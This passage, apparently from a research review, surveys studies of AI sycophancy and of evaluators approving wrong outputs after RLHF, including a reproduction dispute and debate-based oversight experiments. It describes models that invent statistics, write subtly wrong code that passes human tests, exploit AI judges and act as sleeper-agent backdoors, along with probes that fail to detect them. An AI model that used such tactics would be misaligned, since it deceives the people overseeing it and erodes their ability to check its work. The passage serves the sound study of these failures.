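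Real users do not always reward more agreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about things like investments and charitable giving, some after talking to a chatbot. The standard chatbot already favored arguments for whatever the person was inclined to do. People who talked to a version instructed to be more sycophantic found it less useful and enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be about as agreeable as users want. If so, training on users' approval would eventually stop increasing sycophancy, though not necessarily at a level that keeps answers accurate.

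### Whether newer models are less sycophantic

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show no steady rise or fall in sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them were sycophantic, and there was no statistically significant trend since 2024.

Sycophancy has both risen and fallen between successive models from the same developer. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scores three generations of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, with higher scores meaning more of it. The average rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more often dismissive or discouraging.

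Current models still give way under sustained pressure. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, had a simulated user press eight widely used models over five rounds of conversation. The models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios. When told to put accuracy first, they failed far fewer but tended to become cold toward the user. The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that another model had failed, so these rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use.

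Studies of sycophancy are hard to compare because they measure different things. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that researchers had not checked whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. The choice of test can reverse the result. In Yang and colleagues' data, Tülu 3 agreed more with users' opinions after all its training than before it (93.5% against 72.1%), but it abandoned correct factual answers less often (45.7% against 59.0%).

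### Raters who already hold the false belief

A user who is wrongly certain that Georgia grows the most peaches will approve that answer however the model words it. The mistake need not be subtle, and anyone else could find it with a quick search. Sycophancy therefore shows that training on approval can make answers less accurate, but not that it makes mistakes harder for other people to spot.

Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers, 10 of which repeat the user's own belief. The user approves all 10 of those and 3 of the others, a false positive rate of 65%. After training on approval, the model gives 40 wrong answers, and 30 of them repeat the user's belief. The user now approves 33 of the 40, or 83%. A neutral rater who approves 30% of both kinds of wrong answer would have the same false positive rate before and after training, even though the model became much less accurate.

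The source of the agreement is also uncertain, because a model that imitates human conversation and one that has learned to earn approval could respond to a paired prompt in the same way. None of these studies compared the sycophancy of otherwise identical models trained on approval and on an oracle reward. None asked neutral people to judge an ordinary model's answers before and after training on approval. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers were neutral, but the false answers they read came from a model instructed to deceive.

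## The RLHF experiments on question answering and programming

Wen and colleagues had neutral people spend about 150 hours judging models' answers from before and after RLHF, and reported the results at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. People approved many more wrong answers after RLHF, although the models were hardly more accurate. Other researchers later examined the code and found faults that change what the question-answering results mean.

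### How the experiments worked

For each QuALITY question, Wen and colleagues kept the correct option and the most tempting of the three wrong ones. The model had to choose between them and argue for its choice. For each APPS problem, it had to write a Python program.

Both starting models had 7 billion parameters. LLaMA-2-7B first learned to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B learned to imitate 2,148 reference programs. The researchers then trained them with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, against three proxy rewards:

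| Task | Proxy reward | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Task-specific reward model | 8,525 verdicts on answers with arguments, from people who had no time limit in an earlier debate experiment |
| Question answering | General reward model | 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' replies |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | The researchers' own observations of how people check programs |

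The researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the question-answering outputs. Most were teachers, writers, editors and students. After a trial of ten items each, the researchers kept 35 and dismissed those who made too many errors or simply agreed with the model. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 candidates, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students with experience in Python.

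The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program, but the interface stopped them from copying the code into a chatbot. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The researchers counted only ratings above 50% as approval, so an unsure evaluator counted as disapproving. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts ($3 instead of $1.50 per question for the readers), and the programmers' payments also discouraged answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the confidence levels as true probabilities.

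The evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions in each setting. The model was right both before and after RLHF on about 100 of these, wrong both times on about 100, and changed in correctness on the remaining 50. The researchers weighted the verdicts to estimate accuracy, approval and overall error for the full range of questions.

### How much evaluators' errors increased

All three settings showed the same pattern:

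| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Overall error | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in the false positive rate as "24.1%" for question answering, where the figure is for the task-specific reward, and "18.3%" for programming. Both are percentage-point increases. In relative terms, evaluators became about 60% more likely to approve a wrong answer in both settings.

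The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the rise cannot be explained by the later failures being on harder questions. That leaves about 100 questions per setting. If one person judged each output, the standard error of each rise would be about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain rises of 18 to 24 points.

The other two measures help to show whether evaluators had merely become more lenient. Adding the approval rate to overall error counts wrong outputs that won approval twice and every correct output once. So the share of all outputs that were wrong but approved equals:

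(approval rate + overall error − accuracy) / 2

Wen and colleagues report that with the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and overall error by 7.4, while accuracy fell by 1.8. Evaluators therefore approved about 9 more wrong outputs per 100 and about the same number of correct ones. The paper's text describes the change in accuracy in the other two settings as very small but gives no exact figure. If accuracy did not change, evaluators approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and no additional correct ones. Under the same assumption, they approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and 5 fewer correct ones with the task-specific reward.

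So the evaluators had become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not just more lenient. With the task-specific reward, their overall error was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

### Whether the evaluators tried as hard

Most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones, made more errors after RLHF. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The programming result is the least secure statistically (p = 0.049) because it comes from ten people.

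Evaluators might also have put less effort into the trained models' outputs. The programmers spent slightly longer on them, an average of 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, so they did not hurry. But the time limit kept them from taking longer, so their times are little evidence of how carefully they read.

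Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. After RLHF, readers more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. Programmers made their extra mistakes mostly at 75% confidence, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the programmers knowing that the problems were hard and bugs were easy to miss.

### What made the wrong outputs convincing

Before RLHF, the question-answering model already invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to its answer. After RLHF, the invented evidence became more persuasive. In one example, the model had to predict the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. It supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

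The trained model also picked real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, which are harder to catch because they do appear in the passage. It contradicted itself less often and usually defended its choice throughout, whereas the starting model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. Its reasoning errors were more often subtle mistakes about cause and effect.

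In the programming experiment, evaluators typically wrote three to five tests for a program. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of them, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. One problem asked for statistics about the words in a text, some of them in parentheses. The trained model's program passed all four of the evaluator's tests, and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

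The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. When evaluators could not follow a program's logic, they relied on tests, the check the program was most likely to pass.

Evaluators often began by looking for code that would fail in edge cases. On a problem about selling cinema tickets to people in line, they noticed that the starting model's program could look for a customer ahead of the first one. The trained model's program did not have this error. It was still wrong, but it passed all five tests its evaluator wrote.

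Apart from the measurements of helper functions and branching, these descriptions come from selected examples and evaluators' comments. They show how people came to approve wrong outputs, but not how much of the rise each trick caused.

### Intended and unintended sophistry

Wen and colleagues call what they found "U-Sophistry", where U stands for unintended. They contrast it with "I-Sophistry", in which researchers deliberately use a model's instructions, training examples or reward to push it to mislead. The persuasive endorsements of misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' study are an example of I-Sophistry, since the model that wrote them had instructions to deceive.

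Another example is the "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), a model trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appears in its instructions. Such models are convenient for testing ways to detect deception, but a method that works on them may fail on a model that became misleading by accident.

Wen and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. An earlier probe had scored 99.3% at detecting the sleeper agent's flawed programs, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% means that every flawed program ranks as more suspicious than every correct one. The researchers adapted the method to their own RLHF-trained programming model and tried many settings, but even the best result was little better than guessing.

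One possible reason is that the sleeper agent switches between two ways of behaving, and the probe can detect the switch. The RLHF-trained model may have no such switch. It writes programs to earn reward, and some of them are wrong. If nothing inside the model distinguishes its mistakes from its successes, no probe can detect the mistakes.

Whether the optimization effect was intended matters for judging how often it arises in ordinary development. Wen and colleagues wrote that they had used a standard RLHF process, and much of the later dispute is about this claim.

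### Training on the gold label instead

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the oracle reward to separate the effect of the approval signal from the effect of further training in general. Evaluators then judged these models' answers to 160 of the 250 questions, chosen at random.

When the reward was correct, accuracy improved on both tasks. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the proxy rewards. In programming, evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program was correct. Since the learning algorithm could improve accuracy with a correct reward, the researchers blame flaws in the proxy rewards for the much larger rise in errors under RLHF.

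For programming, the comparison is fairly good evidence of an optimization effect, because evaluators judged the program itself and both rewards depended only on what the program did when it ran. The comparison is still not ideal, because the oracle-trained model was more accurate than the proxy-trained model. The two models also failed on somewhat different questions, so the two increases in the false positive rate were not measured on the same mistakes.

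A bigger weakness of the question-answering comparison is that the oracle reward depended only on the chosen option, so training did not reward good explanations. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators answered "unsure", which counted as disapproval. The false positive rate can therefore be low because the explanations were too poor to convince evaluators, even if they didn't notice that the answers were wrong.

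Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators approve 65 of 100 wrong answers from a model trained on approval and 45 from one trained on the oracle reward. If the second model had also learned to explain its answers clearly, evaluators might have approved 55 of its wrong answers. Half of the 20-point gap would then be due to clear explanations and half to the approval signal. Separating these effects would have required a model that learned to choose correctly and explain well without being rewarded for making wrong answers convincing.

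### The re-examination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to extend the experiments from human feedback to AI feedback. While reproducing the results, they found problems in the code. They describe these problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in December 2025 and accepted for ICLR's 2026 blog track.

They ran the original question-answering code with the general reward model and got the same pattern in the automatic measures, with the proxy reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained models had almost stopped choosing between the options. They gave the same letter in about 98% of cases, A in some runs and B in others. The original starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time, which the original team had not known.

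Chandna and colleagues traced this to the code, which gave the model only the first 482 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to settle the question. For 86 to 88% of the questions, it did not. GPT-4o's judgments were reasonably reliable, since it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly with the full story.

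The reward models received even less information. Their input was the question, the two options and the model's argument, with none of the story. They could reward an argument for resembling good arguments, but could not check it against the story.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. This required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, because LLaMA-2 cannot read more than 4,096 tokens at once. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Finally, they put both faults back while keeping the newer model and the new instructions. They counted a run as reward hacking if the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell:

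| | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Original setup | about 52% → 50% | yes |
| Full stories, newer model, new instructions | 49% → 72% | no |
| Shortened stories again, newer model, new instructions | stayed near chance | no |

The original model scored about 50%, which is what guessing between two options would achieve, so it had learned practically nothing about the stories. The repaired model answered most questions correctly.

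Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but the third row shows that the hacking did not return when they took the information away again. The newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to prevent it in that run. They did not test these two changes separately, and they did not fix one of the information faults while leaving the other. Each run needed eight specialized processors for about three days, and their academic budget was small.

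They also covered only one of the three settings, and no people judged their repaired model's answers. They argue that a model has to exploit its proxy reward before it can exploit people, so the human result should disappear along with the reward hacking. Given their definition, that inference is too strong, because a model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become more convincing, as in the earlier worked example of reweighting. The repaired model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody knows how often people would have approved those answers.

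The programming experiment had milder versions of the same faults. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why people found them hard to read. They did not rerun the training for this task, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect there.

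### The original team's reply

The original researchers replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose, to simulate supervision by people who have too little time to check every answer against a long text. Earlier studies had also used judges who could not read the whole story. The researchers added that popular training software commonly shortens long inputs, and that although the largest labs may be able to afford long inputs, many other companies cannot.

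They also defended the word "unintended". They had not instructed the models to deceive, trained them on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, using a reward that a model can exploit does not mean intending the exploitation, since every reward learned from human preferences can be exploited. But they accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about what counts as intended.

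The argument about realistic supervision has some merit, because many real raters skim or skip the source. But the supervision in the experiment was worse than that. The human evaluators had three minutes with the passage, and the proxy for human judgment had no access to it. In the earlier debate research, judges who could not read the whole story had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations appeared in it. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the paper mentions neither fault, so its readers could not judge how realistic the training was.

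Limited supervision is a reason to hide the passage from the reward model, because raters lack time, but it does not explain why the model answering the questions was given so little of the story. The reply defends shortening that model's input only as a common engineering compromise. Developers do shorten inputs, but they would normally avoid training a model on questions when nearly nine in ten cannot be answered from the shortened text.

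The dispute over whether the faults were deliberate has limited importance, because either way the question-answering experiments cannot show what happens when developers give a model and its reward model the text that both need. Accidental faults would still have made the training unrepresentative, and deliberate ones would have been a departure from standard practice. The researchers did not intend the models to mislead in either case.

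### What the faults do to the result

An invented example shows how the faults steer training toward persuasion. Suppose a model can write plain or polished arguments, and a reward model without access to the story approves 40% of the plain ones and 70% of the polished ones, whether or not the answer is right. The model can then raise its approval rate by 30 percentage points by learning to polish its arguments, but not by learning to answer correctly.

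If the reward model can read the story, it might approve 80% of correct answers, 50% of polished wrong ones and 30% of plain wrong ones. A model that reads the story and always answers correctly then gets 80% of its answers approved. A model that cannot see enough of the story has to guess and is right half the time, so it gets 55% approved with plain arguments and 65% with polished ones. It can raise its reward only by polishing its arguments. Either fault alone can therefore make persuasion the only way to get more reward, and the original experiments had both.

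With both faults fixed, training mostly rewards accuracy, but it still rewards polishing on questions that the model cannot answer. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 72% and all the remaining wrong answers are polished, so the reward model approves 50% of wrong answers instead of 30%. With fewer wrong answers overall, the number approved per 100 questions still falls slightly, from 15 to 14. In a realistic setup, the optimization effect could therefore be present but do much less damage than the original figures suggest.

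The re-examination does not challenge the human measurements. Evaluators approved more wrong answers after RLHF. They had the full passage and did not know which model had written each answer. Tricks that the model learned against a reward model that could not see the passage also worked on people who could, at least when they had three minutes to judge. This is good evidence that tricks learned against a proxy can transfer to people.

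The question-answering experiments may have been closer to debate research than anyone intended. If the original trained models gave nearly the same letter every time, as the reproduced models did, they were in effect arguing for answers assigned by chance. Khan and colleagues' consultants, who argued for a single answer, were in much the same position. If so, the experiments show that training on approval can make a model a better advocate for an arbitrary answer. They provide less evidence about a model that usually knows the answer and sometimes gets it wrong.

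The experiments also do not show a model giving up truth for persuasion, although later work such as *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) cites them as a case in which models move from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones. Before RLHF, the general-reward model was about 52% accurate at choosing between two options, which is close to chance, so it had little accuracy to lose.

In Wen and colleagues' oracle experiment, accuracy on question answering improved when the reward was correctness. This does not fit perfectly with the view that the model could not learn to be right. If that training used the same shortened stories, the model may have learned from the few that contained enough information, or from clues in how the options were worded. Either way, some improvement was possible, and training with the approval reward did not produce it. But there was probably much less room for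 improvement than with full stories.

The programming result is better supported. Most problem descriptions were complete, the oracle comparison is more informative there, and the two-test reward resembled how people checked programs. But the study was small, with one 7-billion-parameter model and ten student evaluators, and its reward was a rule the researchers wrote rather than a model that learned from human ratings. The 18-point rise supports an optimization effect on code, but it is still unknown how large that effect is when developers train on real ratings, with complete problems and longer programs.

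### Better mistakes or better skills

Some of what the models learned looks like ordinary competence. Good writers do not contradict themselves, and good programmers do not write code that looks for a customer ahead of the first one in line. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that the wrong solutions of stronger problem solvers also contained fewer contradictions. Perhaps RLHF made the models somewhat better at the tasks, and evaluators struggled for the same reason they struggle with any stronger model.

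The measure of accuracy could have hidden such an improvement, because a program that passes 33 of 34 tests counts as wrong, just like one that passes none. In four of the published examples, Wen and colleagues give the share of APPS tests that each wrong program passed before and after RLHF. The share rose in two of them, from 0% to 26.8% and from 34.2% to 44.7%. It fell in the other two, from 58.1% to 32.6% and from 58.3% to 26.8%. In all four, the evaluator's own tests failed to reveal that the trained model's program was wrong. Four hand-picked cases cannot establish an average, but they show that a program can become more convincing while getting either closer to correct or further from it.

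The oracle-trained programming model provides a better test. It became more competent by a stricter standard, so it should also have made fewer careless mistakes. If evaluators had been relying on those mistakes to spot wrong programs, they should have approved many more of this model's wrong programs too. Its false positive rate rose much less than the proxy-trained model's, which suggests that competence explains only a small part of the rise under the proxy reward. Question answering offers no such test because the oracle reward did not improve the model's arguments.

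Other changes are harder to describe as gains in competence. Programmers generally consider tangled code without helper functions bad practice, and a program that handles simple inputs but fails on most others seems better mainly to someone who tests only simple inputs. Invented statistics make an argument more convincing but add no evidence for it.

More coherent arguments count as an optimization effect if an equally accurate model trained on the oracle reward would argue less coherently, whether or not coherence is an admirable skill. Coherence that comes from a larger model or more pretraining is part of the capability effect, and a developer could not remove it by no longer training the model on evaluators' approval.

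## Experiments in which capability and training signal both vary

Wen and colleagues trained models of a single size, so their experiments cannot show whether a more capable model would exploit an evaluator's weaknesses more. A more capable model may be better at finding those weaknesses, but it can also earn more approval by getting the answer right. Several other experiments vary both capability and the signal used for training or selection, but each omits part of the four-way comparison needed to measure how the two interact.

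### A model that overtakes its judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct of these experiments in August 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker model for most of the training.

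The experiment had three arms, which all began with the same model:

| Arm | What determines a solution's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | The judge's votes after reading the solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | The judge's votes after reading the solution and a critique of it | 74.7% |
| RLVR | Whether the final answer matches the reference answer | 77.3% |

In the debate arm, one model learned to write both the solutions and the critiques. A solution's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critique's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the reference answers for training in the RLVR arm, but only to measure accuracy in the other two.

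Under RLAIF, the reward kept rising during training, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The Matthews coefficient, which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the gold labels, declined steadily. Under debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy remained near its peak. Debate also closed about 45% of the gap between the RLAIF and RLVR peaks, but this is a gain of only about two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Developers without reference answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would not know when to stop RLAIF training.

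The RLAIF model learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and add text suggesting that someone had already checked the solution. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues report that every model trained alone on the judge's verdicts learned to exploit the judge. When the judge was shown two solutions and asked to pick the better one, much as people usually are in RLHF, the model exploited it even faster, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. Requiring solutions in short, numbered steps did not help either.

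### Why falling accuracy points to optimization

Early in the RLAIF run, accuracy and reward rose together while the judge became less reliable. Growing capability and training against the judge could both have contributed at that stage, since the model was becoming more capable than its judge. After accuracy peaked, the model solved fewer problems and the judge still became less reliable, which growing capability is unlikely to explain.

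When accuracy falls while reward rises, the two figures can put a lower bound on how often the judge approves wrong solutions. Suppose accuracy drops to 65% while the judge's approval rate rises to 95%. Of every 100 solutions, the judge approves 95, and at most 65 of those can be correct. It must therefore approve at least 30 of the 35 wrong solutions, which makes its false positive rate at least about 86%.

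The changing mix of right and wrong solutions probably doesn't explain the fall in the Matthews coefficient. The judge in the first worked example approves 80% of correct outputs and 40% of wrong ones. If the share of correct outputs fell from 75% to 60% and those approval rates stayed the same, the coefficient would rise slightly, from 0.38 to 0.41.

The model may have become less accurate because it lost skill, or because persuasion earned more reward than solving problems it could still solve. Either way, nothing suggests that it was still becoming more capable.

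To measure the two effects, researchers would also need to know how accurately the same judge grades the RLVR-trained model's solutions. That model became the most accurate of the three without earning reward from the judge. If the judge also approved a growing share of its wrong solutions, that growth would be a capability effect. If the share grew more for an equally accurate RLAIF model, the difference would be the optimization effect. Kenton and colleagues report the RLVR model's accuracy and reward, but they give no figure in the text for the judge's reliability on its solutions. This is the most important comparison missing from the study, and it would require no further training if the researchers have kept the solutions.

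The debate arm cannot take its place, because the judge in that arm also reads a critique. The judge's verdicts may be more reliable because the solutions contain fewer tricks, because the critique exposes the tricks, or both. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Having the judge grade the debate-trained model's solutions without the critiques would show how much the solutions themselves had changed.

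### What a critique does without training

Critiques can make a judge more reliable even when no model is trained. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and grid puzzles. The stronger model in each pair wrote a solution and defended it, and the weaker one judged whether it was correct. The judge read either the solution and its defense alone, or both along with the arguments of a critic, who could agree or disagree with the solution.

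For three of the five pairs, adding the critic lowered the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left the false negative rate roughly unchanged. Nobody had trained the solver to write clearer or more honest solutions, so the improvement came from giving the judge the critic's output to read. A similar effect probably explains some of the judge's reliability in the debate arm of Kenton and colleagues' study.

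The critic made no difference for the other two pairs. In these pairs, it was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarize its arguments instead of checking them. One of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, checked the solution itself in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update that adds mathematics problems, concludes that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

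Greater capability can help evaluators as well as hurt them. Elasky and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models write outputs that are harder to critique but are also better critics. If developers use each new model to critique its own outputs, greater capability could hurt evaluators less than it would if they judged unassisted.

A critic trained against a judge can also exploit it. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models to debate mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack them harshly whether or not they were wrong. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, so training raised false negatives instead of false positives.

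Kenton and colleagues had a similar problem in early runs. Without a word limit, the critic wrote at length and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, although they may also keep the critic from explaining subtle errors. Wells and colleagues also used easier problems. Their model could already solve most of them before training, so it had less to learn about mathematics.

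### Weaker judges and easier lessons

Kenton and colleagues also widened the gap between the model and its judge by weakening the judge. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. The model trained on this judge's verdicts alone exploited it sooner. Adding a critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver answer the critique slowed it further. With the critique and the solver's answer, accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary judge with only a critique.

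These results don't establish that a more capable model would exploit a fixed judge sooner, although it would also widen the gap between model and judge. Weakening the judge leaves the model no better at mathematics, whereas a more capable model could earn more of its reward by solving problems. Another experiment shows that solving problems correctly can be the easier way to win the judge's approval, at least at first. The researchers instructed a model to give wrong final answers and make them convincing, then trained it on the judge's verdicts. Its accuracy was very low at first, but it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as that of a normally instructed model. After the peak, it too began to exploit the judge.

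A model's skill at convincing a judge also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than its skill at mathematics. The researchers repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems. Compared with the RLVR model trained on the full set, the one trained on the smaller set improved faster on its training problems but did worse on new ones. The gap between training problems and new ones grew much less for the model trained on the judge's verdicts.

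Kenton and colleagues say they do not yet understand why the gap in reward is so much smaller with an AI judge. They tentatively suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are specific to certain kinds of problem. A trick that a model learns on a few problems could then mislead the judge on many others. The judge's verdicts also reward correct solutions, so a small gap does not show that only tricks carried over.

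Learning to convince a judge can be hard, however. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a critic for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether that meant defending the solution or attacking it, and the critic improved only slowly. A critic rewarded based on its own verdict learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, so telling them apart was not the main obstacle. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or too hard to change.

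### Selection with the model unchanged

Training changes a model's skill along with its tactics, but best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), by the research group Arcadia Alignment, uses selection as a low-compute substitute for training. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, estimate the probability that each solution was correct. They then calculated what would happen if a developer sampled up to 20 solutions and kept the one with the highest estimate.

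On ten programming questions, stronger selection raised the judge's estimates but lowered accuracy. With the same solver and judge, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points on a set of grid puzzles. The results presumably differed because the judge's favorite solutions tended to be correct for the puzzles but not for the programming questions, as Shapira and colleagues' theorem about selection implies.

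When the judge also read a critique of each programming solution, selection no longer lowered accuracy. Choosing the most damaging of several critiques had no measurable further benefit. This agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that one critique provides most of the benefit of a debate, but the evidence is limited because the main experiments used only 28 questions, chosen partly because the solver often failed them. Selection also cannot show how a trick spreads from one question to another, since each question has its own pool of solutions.

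Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, varied both the model and the strength of selection. Judges answered QuALITY questions without seeing the stories. A consultant model, which could read the story, argued for one of two answers and could support its case with quotations that a tool checked against the text. In the debate condition, two models argued for opposite answers. Another model, which could not see the story, selected the arguments most likely to persuade the judge.

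Each consultant argued once for the correct answer and once for the wrong one, so question difficulty cannot explain its effect on the judges. With the underlying model unchanged, stronger selection made the judges less accurate because it helped consultants more when they defended wrong answers, which is an optimization effect. The fall in accuracy with "stronger" consultants is weaker evidence of a capability effect than it may seem, since some of their strength comes from selection.

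Khan and colleagues suggest this may be because RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for wrong answers.

In debates, more persuasive models made judges more accurate. Selection helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. The underlying model was the best predictor of how persuasive a debater would be, with GPT-4-Turbo ahead of the others, so capability mattered more than selection in this respect. The table gives judges' accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo argued and the researchers kept the best of 16 arguments:

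| | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Persuasiveness, whether from capability or selection, can thus raise or lower a judge's accuracy, depending on whether anyone argues the other side. The result may not hold where judges cannot verify the evidence. Khan and colleagues point out that, without a tool for checking quotations, a debater could invent a story that fits the wrong answer.

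### Size and later training

Hackenburg and colleagues' study of political persuasion separates model size from later training more cleanly than any of these debate experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the facts in more than 91,000 conversations, which makes it possible to compare what each change did to persuasion and to accuracy:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of claims that were accurate |
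|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power, same later training | +1.8 points | Increase |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies from two open models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Newer release of GPT-4o, about the same size | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Larger models were more persuasive and more accurate, whereas selection for persuasion made models more persuasive but less accurate. The GPT-4o comparison fits this pattern, but OpenAI has not disclosed how the two releases' training differed, so the comparison cannot show that training for approval was responsible.

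Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and they tended to make more mistakes when they did so. The mistakes do not seem to be why people were persuaded, because when the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive.

Selection also had less effect on models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It made them an average of 0.6 points more persuasive, compared with 2.3 points for the open models. The researchers suspect that the companies' models gave more uniform replies, which left less to choose from. The result suggests that optimizing a stronger model does not always produce a larger gain. But it doesn't establish that greater capability reduces the gain, because the companies' models differed from the open ones in both size and training.

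None of these persuasion figures measures evaluator error, because someone persuaded by accurate facts counts the same as someone who was misled.

Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) come closer to studying evaluator error because they had people check answers that could be right or wrong. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concludes in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that human supervision is not a solution because people rely too much on models.

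In a summary of the study for Science Media Centre Spain, Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, said that larger and more extensively trained models do better on hard tasks but are less reliable on simple ones. This summary combines size and training, and the study cannot show which of them makes errors harder to catch.

### Whether capable models exploit flawed rewards more

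Two studies from 2022 gave different answers about how capability and training signal interact. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying capability in four simulated environments where the reward used for training (the proxy reward) differed from what the designers wanted (the true reward). More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability crossed a threshold, because the agent switched to a different kind of behavior.

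Pan and colleagues used "capability" broadly, varying the model's size, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. Longer training on a flawed reward is optimization pressure under the definitions used here, so a fall in true reward with training time would be an optimization effect. Model size is the closest of the four to capability as defined here.

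In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), their main result was that as optimization moves a language model away from its starting point, the true reward at first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines.

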